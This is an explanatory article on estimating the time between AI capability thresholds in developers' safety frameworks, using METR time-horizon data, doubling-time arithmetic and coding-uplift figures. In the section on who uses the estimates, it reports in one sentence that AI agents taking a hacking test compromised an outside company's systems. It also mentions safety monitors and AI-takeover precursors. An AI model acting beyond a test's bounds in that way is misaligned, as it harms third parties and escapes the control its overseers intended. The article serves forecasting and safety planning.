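# Estimating the time between successive AI capability thresholds

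## Capability thresholds and the time between them

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer, an outside evaluator or a forecaster says something important changes, usually because it brings a new danger or a need for stronger protections. AI companies have published lists of these thresholds, in rising order, since 2023. People who must prepare for the higher thresholds want to know how long AI will take to reach them from the lower ones. Estimates of that time are based on test results and the dates of past announcements.

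On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity on its risk scale. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when a person supplies only the goal. OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the announcement, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

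The top level of a scale like this gives almost no warning by itself, because the model already existed by the time OpenAI's tests raised the alarm. The warning has to come from the level below. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, so anyone who took that as the signal to prepare for Critical had about six months. Nobody could have predicted that interval from the scale, which ranks the levels but doesn't specify how far apart they are.

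### Safety frameworks

OpenAI's scale is part of its safety framework, a document setting out how a company will test its models for severe dangers and what protections it will apply at each level of danger. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, nine of which use capability thresholds. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

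Companies match safeguards to capability levels partly because strong safeguards are expensive, and they would rather not pay for them on a model that cannot do much harm. OpenAI now runs monitors over its most capable models during training and testing, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing at roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

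The other reason is ignorance about future models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote its first framework in 2023 to address risks that did not exist yet. Anthropic (2026) describes the solution as a set of if-then commitments, which require the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood the models concerned.

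OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

This arrangement makes the time between levels matter. A company that waits for the lower level before it writes the standard for the upper one has only the time in between to write it, build the safeguards and test them. In the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to forecast future risks so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures". In the 2025 version, OpenAI applied this to AI that improves AI by requiring itself to make significant progress by High on the safety and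 security investments it will need at Critical.

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds in some domains, called Tracked Capability Levels, to spot less extreme risks sooner. Whether this gives enough notice to be useful depends on how long models take to get from one level to the next.

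### First crossings, intervals and windows

The first crossing of a threshold is the earliest date on which an AI system meets it. An interval is the calendar time between the first crossings of two successive thresholds. Both definitions depend on whose systems count. If an interval starts with one company's model and ends with a competitor's, it reflects both the pace of progress and one company's lead over the other.

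Nobody observes the moment a model crosses a threshold. Astra presumably crossed the Critical threshold during training, before the tests that led to the August announcement, but OpenAI did not say it believed the model met the definition until 1 September. Counted from February, the gap between High and Critical is about six months to the August announcement or about seven to the September one.

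Threshold crossings are harder to date in biology. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, though the results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Where one exists, the first crossing can be dated only to within several months, and an estimate of the interval between two crossings cannot be more precise than their dates.

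The definition of a threshold can also change. In 2023, OpenAI defined a Critical model as one that could produce working attacks "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model could achieve while still failing on some software. Anyone comparing two dates has to check that the same definition applied on both.

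People who plan defences pay particular attention to the capability window, the interval during which AI is capable enough to be concerning but existing safeguards can still contain it. When the window ends depends on the safeguards as well as the AI, so better containment lengthens it even if AI progress does not slow. OpenAI uses the narrower phrase "defender's window" for the time in which defenders can use AI to close security gaps before attackers exploit them.

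### When, and how long after

Forecasts of AI usually estimate the month or year in which AI will cross some threshold. Estimating the time between two thresholds is a different problem, and that estimate can be good even when the predicted dates are badly wrong.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach level A in January 2027 and level B in January 2028. The forecaster then learns that the tests overstated the models' abilities, and pushes both dates back by six months, to July 2027 and July 2028. Both original forecasts were six months too early, but the interval between them is still twelve months.

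Any error that shifts both dates equally leaves the interval between them unchanged. Two people can therefore disagree about how capable today's systems are and still agree on the interval, provided they agree on the speed of progress. But if progress runs at half the assumed rate, the twelve months become twenty-four.

Subtracting one date from another can also increase the error. Suppose each date has a typical error (standard deviation) of three months, and the two errors are independent. The interval then has a typical error of about 4.2 months, the square root of 3² + 3². That is small for a forecast of something five years away, but it is about 70% of a six-month interval. So whether an interval estimate is more or less trustworthy than an arrival forecast depends on how much of the error the two dates share.

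Once AI has crossed the lower threshold, an estimate of the time between the two thresholds is also a forecast of when AI will cross the upper one. For example, the date AI reached OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity has been known since February 2026, so adding an estimate of the time from High to Critical gives a forecast date for Critical.

### From a distance to a number of months

Converting the gap between two capability levels into time requires a rate of progress, which in AI is usually stated as a doubling time, the calendar time a growing quantity takes to double. One such quantity is the length of task that AI can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need for the same work. Suppose AI can handle 10-hour tasks now and the threshold of interest is 80 hours. Reaching it takes three doublings (10 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40 to 80), so if each takes four months (an invented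 figure), the interval is twelve months. Under steady doubling, the last doubling takes as long as the first, even though it adds 40 hours rather than 10. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the upper level to the lower, and it need not be a whole number. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, or a little over thirteen months at the same rate.

A score with a maximum cannot keep doubling. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking contest, between August and November 2025. That is about one and a half doublings in three months, but extrapolating this rate makes no sense because one more doubling would put the score above 150%.

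The general procedure has four steps, whatever the measure:

1. Place both thresholds on one scale. In the example, the scale is task length and the thresholds sit at 10 and 80 hours.
2. Measure the distance between them, here three doublings.
3. Divide the distance by the speed. Three doublings at a rate of three a year take one year.
4. Adjust for changes in speed. If the doublings take four, three and two months because progress is accelerating (AI that does AI research is one possible cause), the interval shrinks from twelve months to nine. If they take four, five and six, it grows to fifteen.

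The arithmetic is trivial, but the first step requires most of the judgement because companies define their thresholds in words, such as "many hardened real-world critical systems", rather than in hours.

The evidence on speed comes from three sources of data. One is growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which already has a natural unit. Another is changes in scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Benchmarks cover many more subjects than the task-length measurements, but their scores have a ceiling, so researchers need to convert them before treating them as distances.

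The remaining source is the dates on which developers declared that a model had reached a risk level. Subtracting one date from another, as with February and August 2026 above, estimates the time between the thresholds people care about without using the scale. But there are few such declarations, and a company makes each one after finishing its tests and deliberations, which may be some time after the model crossed the threshold.

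### Who uses the estimates

Developers need to estimate the interval between thresholds to decide when to start building safeguards. If a safeguard takes longer to build than the interval lasts, work on it has to begin before AI crosses the lower threshold, or the developer has to slow the AI's development. OpenAI did some of the latter in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, it reported that it had paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, that its largest planned training run of that type was on hold, and that a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The large run resumed on 28 August. These delays don't clearly show that six months between High and Critical was too short, because OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside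 company. That incident accounts for at least part of the delay.

A company can assume the worst instead of estimating the time between thresholds. In December 2025, according to Axios, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. That was a sensible precaution, as OpenAI released the first model it treated as High about two months later. But this approach commits a company to paying for the next level's safeguards all the time, and it doesn't help with safeguards that take longer to develop than a model does.

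The time between thresholds also matters for routine oversight. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its thresholds were as far apart as OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels turned out to be, it would publish one or two reports between them.

Legislators need to know whether a law they begin drafting at one threshold can be in force by the next. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would itself persuade governments to act, but it says this mostly did not happen, partly because it was so hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Some rules now make companies look ahead. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including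 at least one that the model has not reached, so there is always a next threshold to estimate. METR's (2025) template, based mainly on the Code, has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the European Commission's taskforce of signatories has also discussed how to produce such forecasts and whether to combine companies' estimates into an industry-wide view.

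Organisations that have to train staff face the same problem with less information. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training and technical support for the defenders of essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a target of using up the subsidised access in six months and announces a pilot to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system staff. OpenAI calls the defender's window "narrowing" but does not say how long it expects the window to last, so a water utility that could send two people on a course next spring would have to guess whether that is soon enough.

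## Turning a described threshold into a number

Companies and forecasters describe thresholds in words, so someone has to choose a measurable quantity to represent the described ability and decide what value counts as reaching the threshold. An error in either choice carries through to the estimated time between thresholds, even if the trend is measured precisely.

### OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity

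Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" unaided for many hardened systems. Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal.

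Testers could measure much of the first condition by giving a model fifty well-defended programs, recording how many it broke into and how severe the flaws were, and logging every time a person had to help. But the framework sets no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". The second condition is even harder to measure, because somebody has to judge whether a strategy is novel.

OpenAI relied on both tests and expert assessment when it decided in September 2026 that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported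 flaws. In the expert-led tests, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI considered these results together and did not name a score that would have decided whether Astra met the threshold.

That is a reasonable way to decide whether a model is dangerous, but it gives a forecaster little to extrapolate. A perfect score doesn't show how far past the threshold a model is, and it is unclear whether two hardened systems count as "many".

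The lower level, High, is no easier to quantify. In the framework, a High model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In December 2025, OpenAI described High differently, as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. By that description, a High model can already do to some systems what a Critical model does to many of them without human help. The levels then differ mainly in how many systems the model can exploit and how much human help it needs, and OpenAI has not given a number for either.

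Task length is an awkward substitute here. David Rein of METR explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, because it wants to separate how long a task takes from how much a person must know to attempt it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as someone else multiplies two-digit numbers, though the equation is harder in an obvious sense. If zero-day exploits are difficult mainly because few people know how to write them, a scale in hours will understate the difficulty.

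### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a numerical threshold for AI R&D, the research and engineering that improve AI systems. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, AI capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the rate of progress made without significant help from AI, compared with both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations. For the second case, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

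In March 2025, Anthropic had two levels for AI R&D, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatic acceleration. The 2026 version has only one, though Anthropic says earlier thresholds may be worth adding. For now, AI R&D has no official lower threshold from which to start an interval.

The second case is measurable in principle. Anthropic can track a capability index, a single score built from many benchmarks, and compare its recent slope with the old one, although the slope won't show why progress sped up. Doubling the rate is also harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9x gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one, or 81x. If computing power still triples, better algorithms have to supply the other 27x, which is three normal years of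 algorithmic progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the conversion further and estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must work. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress must run two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the rate of progress takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to around ten times after several months. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, and each step depends on a debatable assumption.

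In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that one of two main precursors to an AI takeover was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. If Cotra's conversion is roughly right, that threshold is close to Anthropic's doubling of progress, though the two sound quite different.

Even when a threshold is a number, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR, using the private version of that report, calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Outsiders cannot check this.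 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

OpenAI's own threshold for AI self-improvement is much higher. A model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and keeps this up for several months. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also qualify. The LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* objects that neither condition is measurable, because OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement, "several months" or superhuman research. It also argues that the speed condition comes too late. If "several months" means six, AI will have made thirty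 months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone can declare the threshold met.

The post instead proposes halting development when AI has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two months. Two months is its rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, as the post acknowledges, but an outside evaluator could at least test whether an AI has reached it.

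### Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what a company would prefer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes later, when a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the best human team working without AI.

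These definitions have the advantage of being about usefulness rather than test scores, but no company has to make either choice, so nobody will observe one. A company could approximate the AC comparison by having some teams write software without AI, letting AI run similar projects without engineers, and comparing the results. For SAR, humans and AI would have to pursue the same research agenda separately for months on the same computing budget, and someone would have to judge whose discoveries were better. Forecasters use stand-ins instead. The two main ones for AC are the time horizon and coding uplift.

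### Proposed time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the horizon required for AC was three years at 80% success until April 2026, when he cut it to one year. He and his colleagues attribute the cut to the impressiveness of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

Lowering the endpoint from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, this brings AC forward by a little over six months, and that part of his revision had nothing to do with how fast AI was improving. In the same update, Eli Lifland estimated four and a half months per doubling. That half-month difference would have to accumulate over nearly thirteen doublings to affect the forecast as much as Kokotajlo's lower endpoint did.

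METR has argued for a lower bound on the threshold but hasn't estimated the threshold itself. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected that OpenAI's models could plausibly reach a 50% horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most alternative projections also stayed under 20 hours, which METR judged too short for catastrophic risk. On AI R&D, it reasoned that engineers who must review and correct AI-written code spend, at least in some areas, more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it themselves. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need nearly full automation, and an AI that fails half of its 20-hour tasks is too unreliable for that.

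As an illustration, a capability window could open when AI can do 16-hour tasks and close when it can do 167-hour tasks, or about a month of human work. No developer has adopted either endpoint. The table compares the 167-hour level with the other levels, counting a year as twelve such months.

| Upper level | Working hours | Doublings from 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Still too low for catastrophic risk, according to METR | 20 | 0.3 |
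| Illustrative upper end (one month) | 167 | 3.4 |
| Proposed halt in the LessWrong post (two months) | 334 | 4.4 |
| AC, Kokotajlo's estimate since April 2026 (one year, 80% success) | 2,004 | 7.0 |
| AC, Kokotajlo's earlier estimate (three years, 80% success) | 6,012 | 8.6 |

The rows are answers to somewhat different questions, but someone worried about automated AI research could defend any of the last three as the end of the window. The longest of the three resulting windows is almost twice the shortest, and few people disagree by that much about the recent speed of progress.

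The success rate matters too. METR expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so if the 16 hours is a 50% figure, each of the AC rows needs about two more doublings. The 80% figure is also less reliable. According to a note by a main author of METR's time-horizon study, it was something of an afterthought, and METR has too few tasks to estimate it independently of the 50% figure.

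### Whether any finite horizon is enough

The same METR note raises a more basic problem with horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take a person months involve working with other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can stand in for an employee on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. None of METR's tasks involves interacting with a human, so the data don't show which meaning is right. Kokotajlo's figures of one year and three years are both ambiguous in this way.

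There may also be no finite horizon that corresponds to AC. An AI has a finite time horizon only because its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it could do every task that skilled people can, however long, there might be no length at which it failed half the time, and its horizon would be infinite. The METR note calls this a good argument in the case of artificial general intelligence. The forecasters themselves, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite value would correspond to AC.

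Steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon, so the usual arithmetic would be useless. Each doubling would have to take less time than the one before, and the estimate would depend heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrank. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes only 5% less, they fit into 80 months. (Both rates of shrinkage are invented.) The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter of this kind, and the METR note reports that changing it can move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2050.

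The argument is weaker for AC than for AI that can do everything. A company that replaced its software engineers would still have researchers and managers, who could divide a three-year project into pieces of a few weeks and check each piece. An AI with a horizon of a few months might then be enough. But horizon measurements don't show how much of an engineer's value lies in the dividing and checking.

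### Coding uplift as an alternative

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of the people who use it. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made coding uplift their preferred way of locating AC. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the uplift at AC is 20x. The group's full model gives 32x in the median case, but they expect the true figure to be a little lower because the model doesn't account for AI being used on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than humans.

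They argue for switching to uplift because people are much less uncertain about the uplift that AC requires than about the horizon it requires. The arithmetic supports this. An uplift of 1x means no help, so they subtract one from the uplift before counting doublings. Kokotajlo estimates the present uplift at 2x, which puts 20x about 4.2 doublings away and 32x about 5.0. At his five months per doubling, choosing the wrong threshold would shift the forecast by three or four months. They also expect the forecast to depend less on whether growth is accelerating.

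The weakness of this approach is that most of the evidence on current uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. As Filan notes in the AXRP interview, METR had previously found that open-source developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them.

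Estimates of the starting uplift vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey from April 2026 with an average uplift of 4x, and a METR study of developers that measured 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 20x level is 2.7 doublings away from 4x but 6.6 doublings away from 1.2x, a difference of almost twenty months if each doubling takes five months. Using uplift makes the end of the interval easier to place but leaves its start much less certain.

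Lifland and colleagues reply that staff probably do exaggerate, but that a constant bias would not distort the growth rate. That is right if staff always inflate the extra output by the same factor, but even then the starting point is as uncertain as before.

Kwa (2026), who co-led METR's time-horizon study, has tried to estimate uplift without relying on people's opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa applies several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. If Kwa is right, coding uplift at Anthropic is at least 2x, and the disagreement about the starting point shrinks from twenty months to about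 eight.

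## Converting task-horizon doublings into months

Unlike estimates of coding uplift, time-horizon estimates go back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so they are better for measuring the speed of AI progress. METR produces them in four steps, the last of which gives the doubling time used to convert the distance between thresholds into months.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The testers were professionals who averaged about five years' experience and knew the field but not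 the particular project. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks and used its researchers' estimates instead.

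AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR now runs each agent six times on every task and scores each run as a success or a failure, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time an agent takes doesn't affect the score, but when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than a person.

The third step is to fit a curve to the results. For an AI with horizon *h* and a task that takes a person time *t*, METR models the probability of success as:

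p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR finds the values of *h* and β that best match each AI's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half for any β, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours. It would also complete about 9% of 167-hour tasks, so an AI at the bottom of the running example's window can already do a few of the tasks at the top.

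These percentages are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at how it did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line means the horizon doubles at a steady rate, and the slope is the number of doublings per year. For example, a slope of 2.8 gives a doubling time of about 130 days.

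METR knows the slope of its time-horizon trend better than it knows the horizons themselves. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so if METR happened to pick easy ones, every model's horizon would come out too long by a similar factor, which would raise the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various allowances for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The interval between two task lengths depends only on the slope, so this larger error doesn't affect it.

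ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for one bias that could change the slope of the trend line. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than an average tester. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are. Since mainly recent models solve those tasks, METR would be understating recent horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

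### From doublings to months

The earlier rule for steady doubling, written as a formula, is:

interval = log₂(H₂ / H₁) × doubling time

H₁ and H₂ are the horizons at the lower and upper thresholds, which are 16 and 167 hours in the running example. Their ratio is 10.44, and its base-2 logarithm gives 3.38 doublings. The first three doublings take the horizon from 16 to 128 hours, and the remaining 0.38 takes it to 167.

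Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours partly because new employees start to become productive after about a month. An AI that can do month-long tasks might be able to learn the context of a job as a new employee does. METR calls measurements above 16 hours with its January 2026 tasks unreliable, so any estimate from those tasks must extrapolate over the whole window from 16 to 167 hours.

The table applies the formula to METR's doubling times, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets where it gave them.

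| Measurements | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days (166–240) | 23 months (18–27) |
| Whole record, January 2026 tasks | 196.5 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 130.8 days (107–161) | 14.5 months (12–18) |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 88.6 days | 10 months |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 12 months |

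The 207-day figure is from Kwa and colleagues, and the January 2026 figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the January tasks, so its figure for the whole record uses the old estimates for those three models.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that METR added much longer tasks, as well as some that require judgment, on which models do worse.

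Faisal also reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 40-hour horizon, Astra is 1.3 doublings above 16 hours and 2.1 doublings below 167 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would have reached 16 hours in April 2026, about five months before Astra's release in early September, and would reach 167 hours in April 2027. The April 2026 date is at least plausible, because METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, at the same time as its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

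### Why the start date changes the answer

With the January 2026 tasks, the estimate for the same window is 22 months, 14.5 months or 10 months, depending on how far back the trend line starts. Growth was slower in the early years, so a line through the whole record averages that slow growth with the faster growth that followed. Anyone estimating a future interval has to decide which period future growth will resemble.

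Which growth rate to use depends on why growth sped up. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and this kind of training works best. If companies can keep scaling it up at the same pace, the recent rate is the better guide. But reinforcement learning started as a small share of training, and growth in its share may have given a one-off boost. In that case the doubling time should drift back towards seven months, and the window would be nearer 22 months than 10. Another possible cause is that AI is helping with the research, which would be a reason to expect the fast rate to continue.

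Starting the trend later also leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it was based on seven models. METR gave no confidence interval for the 88.6-day figure. The newest models have the widest error bars, and they influence a trend line fitted to a short period more than one fitted to a long period.

Early estimates of a recent trend can also change considerably. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 to that point and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, METR's estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined was 88.6 days. New models and new tasks each accounted for some of the difference.

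### Why the tasks change the answer

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its task suite, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the old and new estimates used mostly the same models. In the running example, this shortens the window from over 18 months to 14.5.

The new tasks made the trend line steeper because they lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which can easily happen because it has no rigid rule for choosing them.

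A later correction had the opposite effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing a mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. METR made the fix in March, so the January doubling times are probably slightly too short.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which AIs solved it, then comparing that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

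AI passed through the easy stretch during the recent period of rapid growth. On the January tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of an hour. Some of the growth in those two years may therefore reflect easy doublings. If so, the fits that start in 2023 and 2024 overestimate the speed of growth at longer lengths, and the window would take longer than 10 or 14.5 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, and above 30 minutes their results are close to what the formula requires. But METR's tasks become sparse well before 167 hours, so nobody has tested the assumption over most of the window.

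By early 2026, METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an AI can do nearly everything in the suite, its horizon depends on a handful of tasks.

The November tasks are long enough to fix this, but most of their human times are estimates, according to Faisal. Very long tasks are expensive to time. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If tasks that METR puts at 167 hours take a skilled person 84, and the 16-hour estimates are right, the window is almost exactly one doubling shorter and, at 3.6 months per doubling, would last under nine months instead of twelve.

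Even so, 3.6 months is the best figure for a window that began in 2026, because it is the only one in the table based on tasks much longer than 16 hours.

### Using 80% success instead of 50%

A 50% success rate is poor for most purposes, so someone might prefer to define the window by 80% horizons. The window would then open when AI succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks and close when it succeeds on 80% of 167-hour tasks.

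Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves both dates later. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings. From similar figures, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that AI will take 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length, assuming horizons double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay is seven to nine months.

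The interval barely changes between the 50% and 80% horizons, because the two have grown at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, which makes the 80% interval about ten days shorter. The intervals would differ more if, for example, 50% horizons doubled every 3.6 months and 80% horizons every 4.2 (an invented figure). The 50% interval would then last 12 months and the 80% interval 14.

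Mixing the two success rates is a worse mistake. If a window opened at a 16-hour horizon with 50% success and closed at a 167-hour horizon with 80% success, the extra doublings would make it last 19 to 21 months rather than 12.

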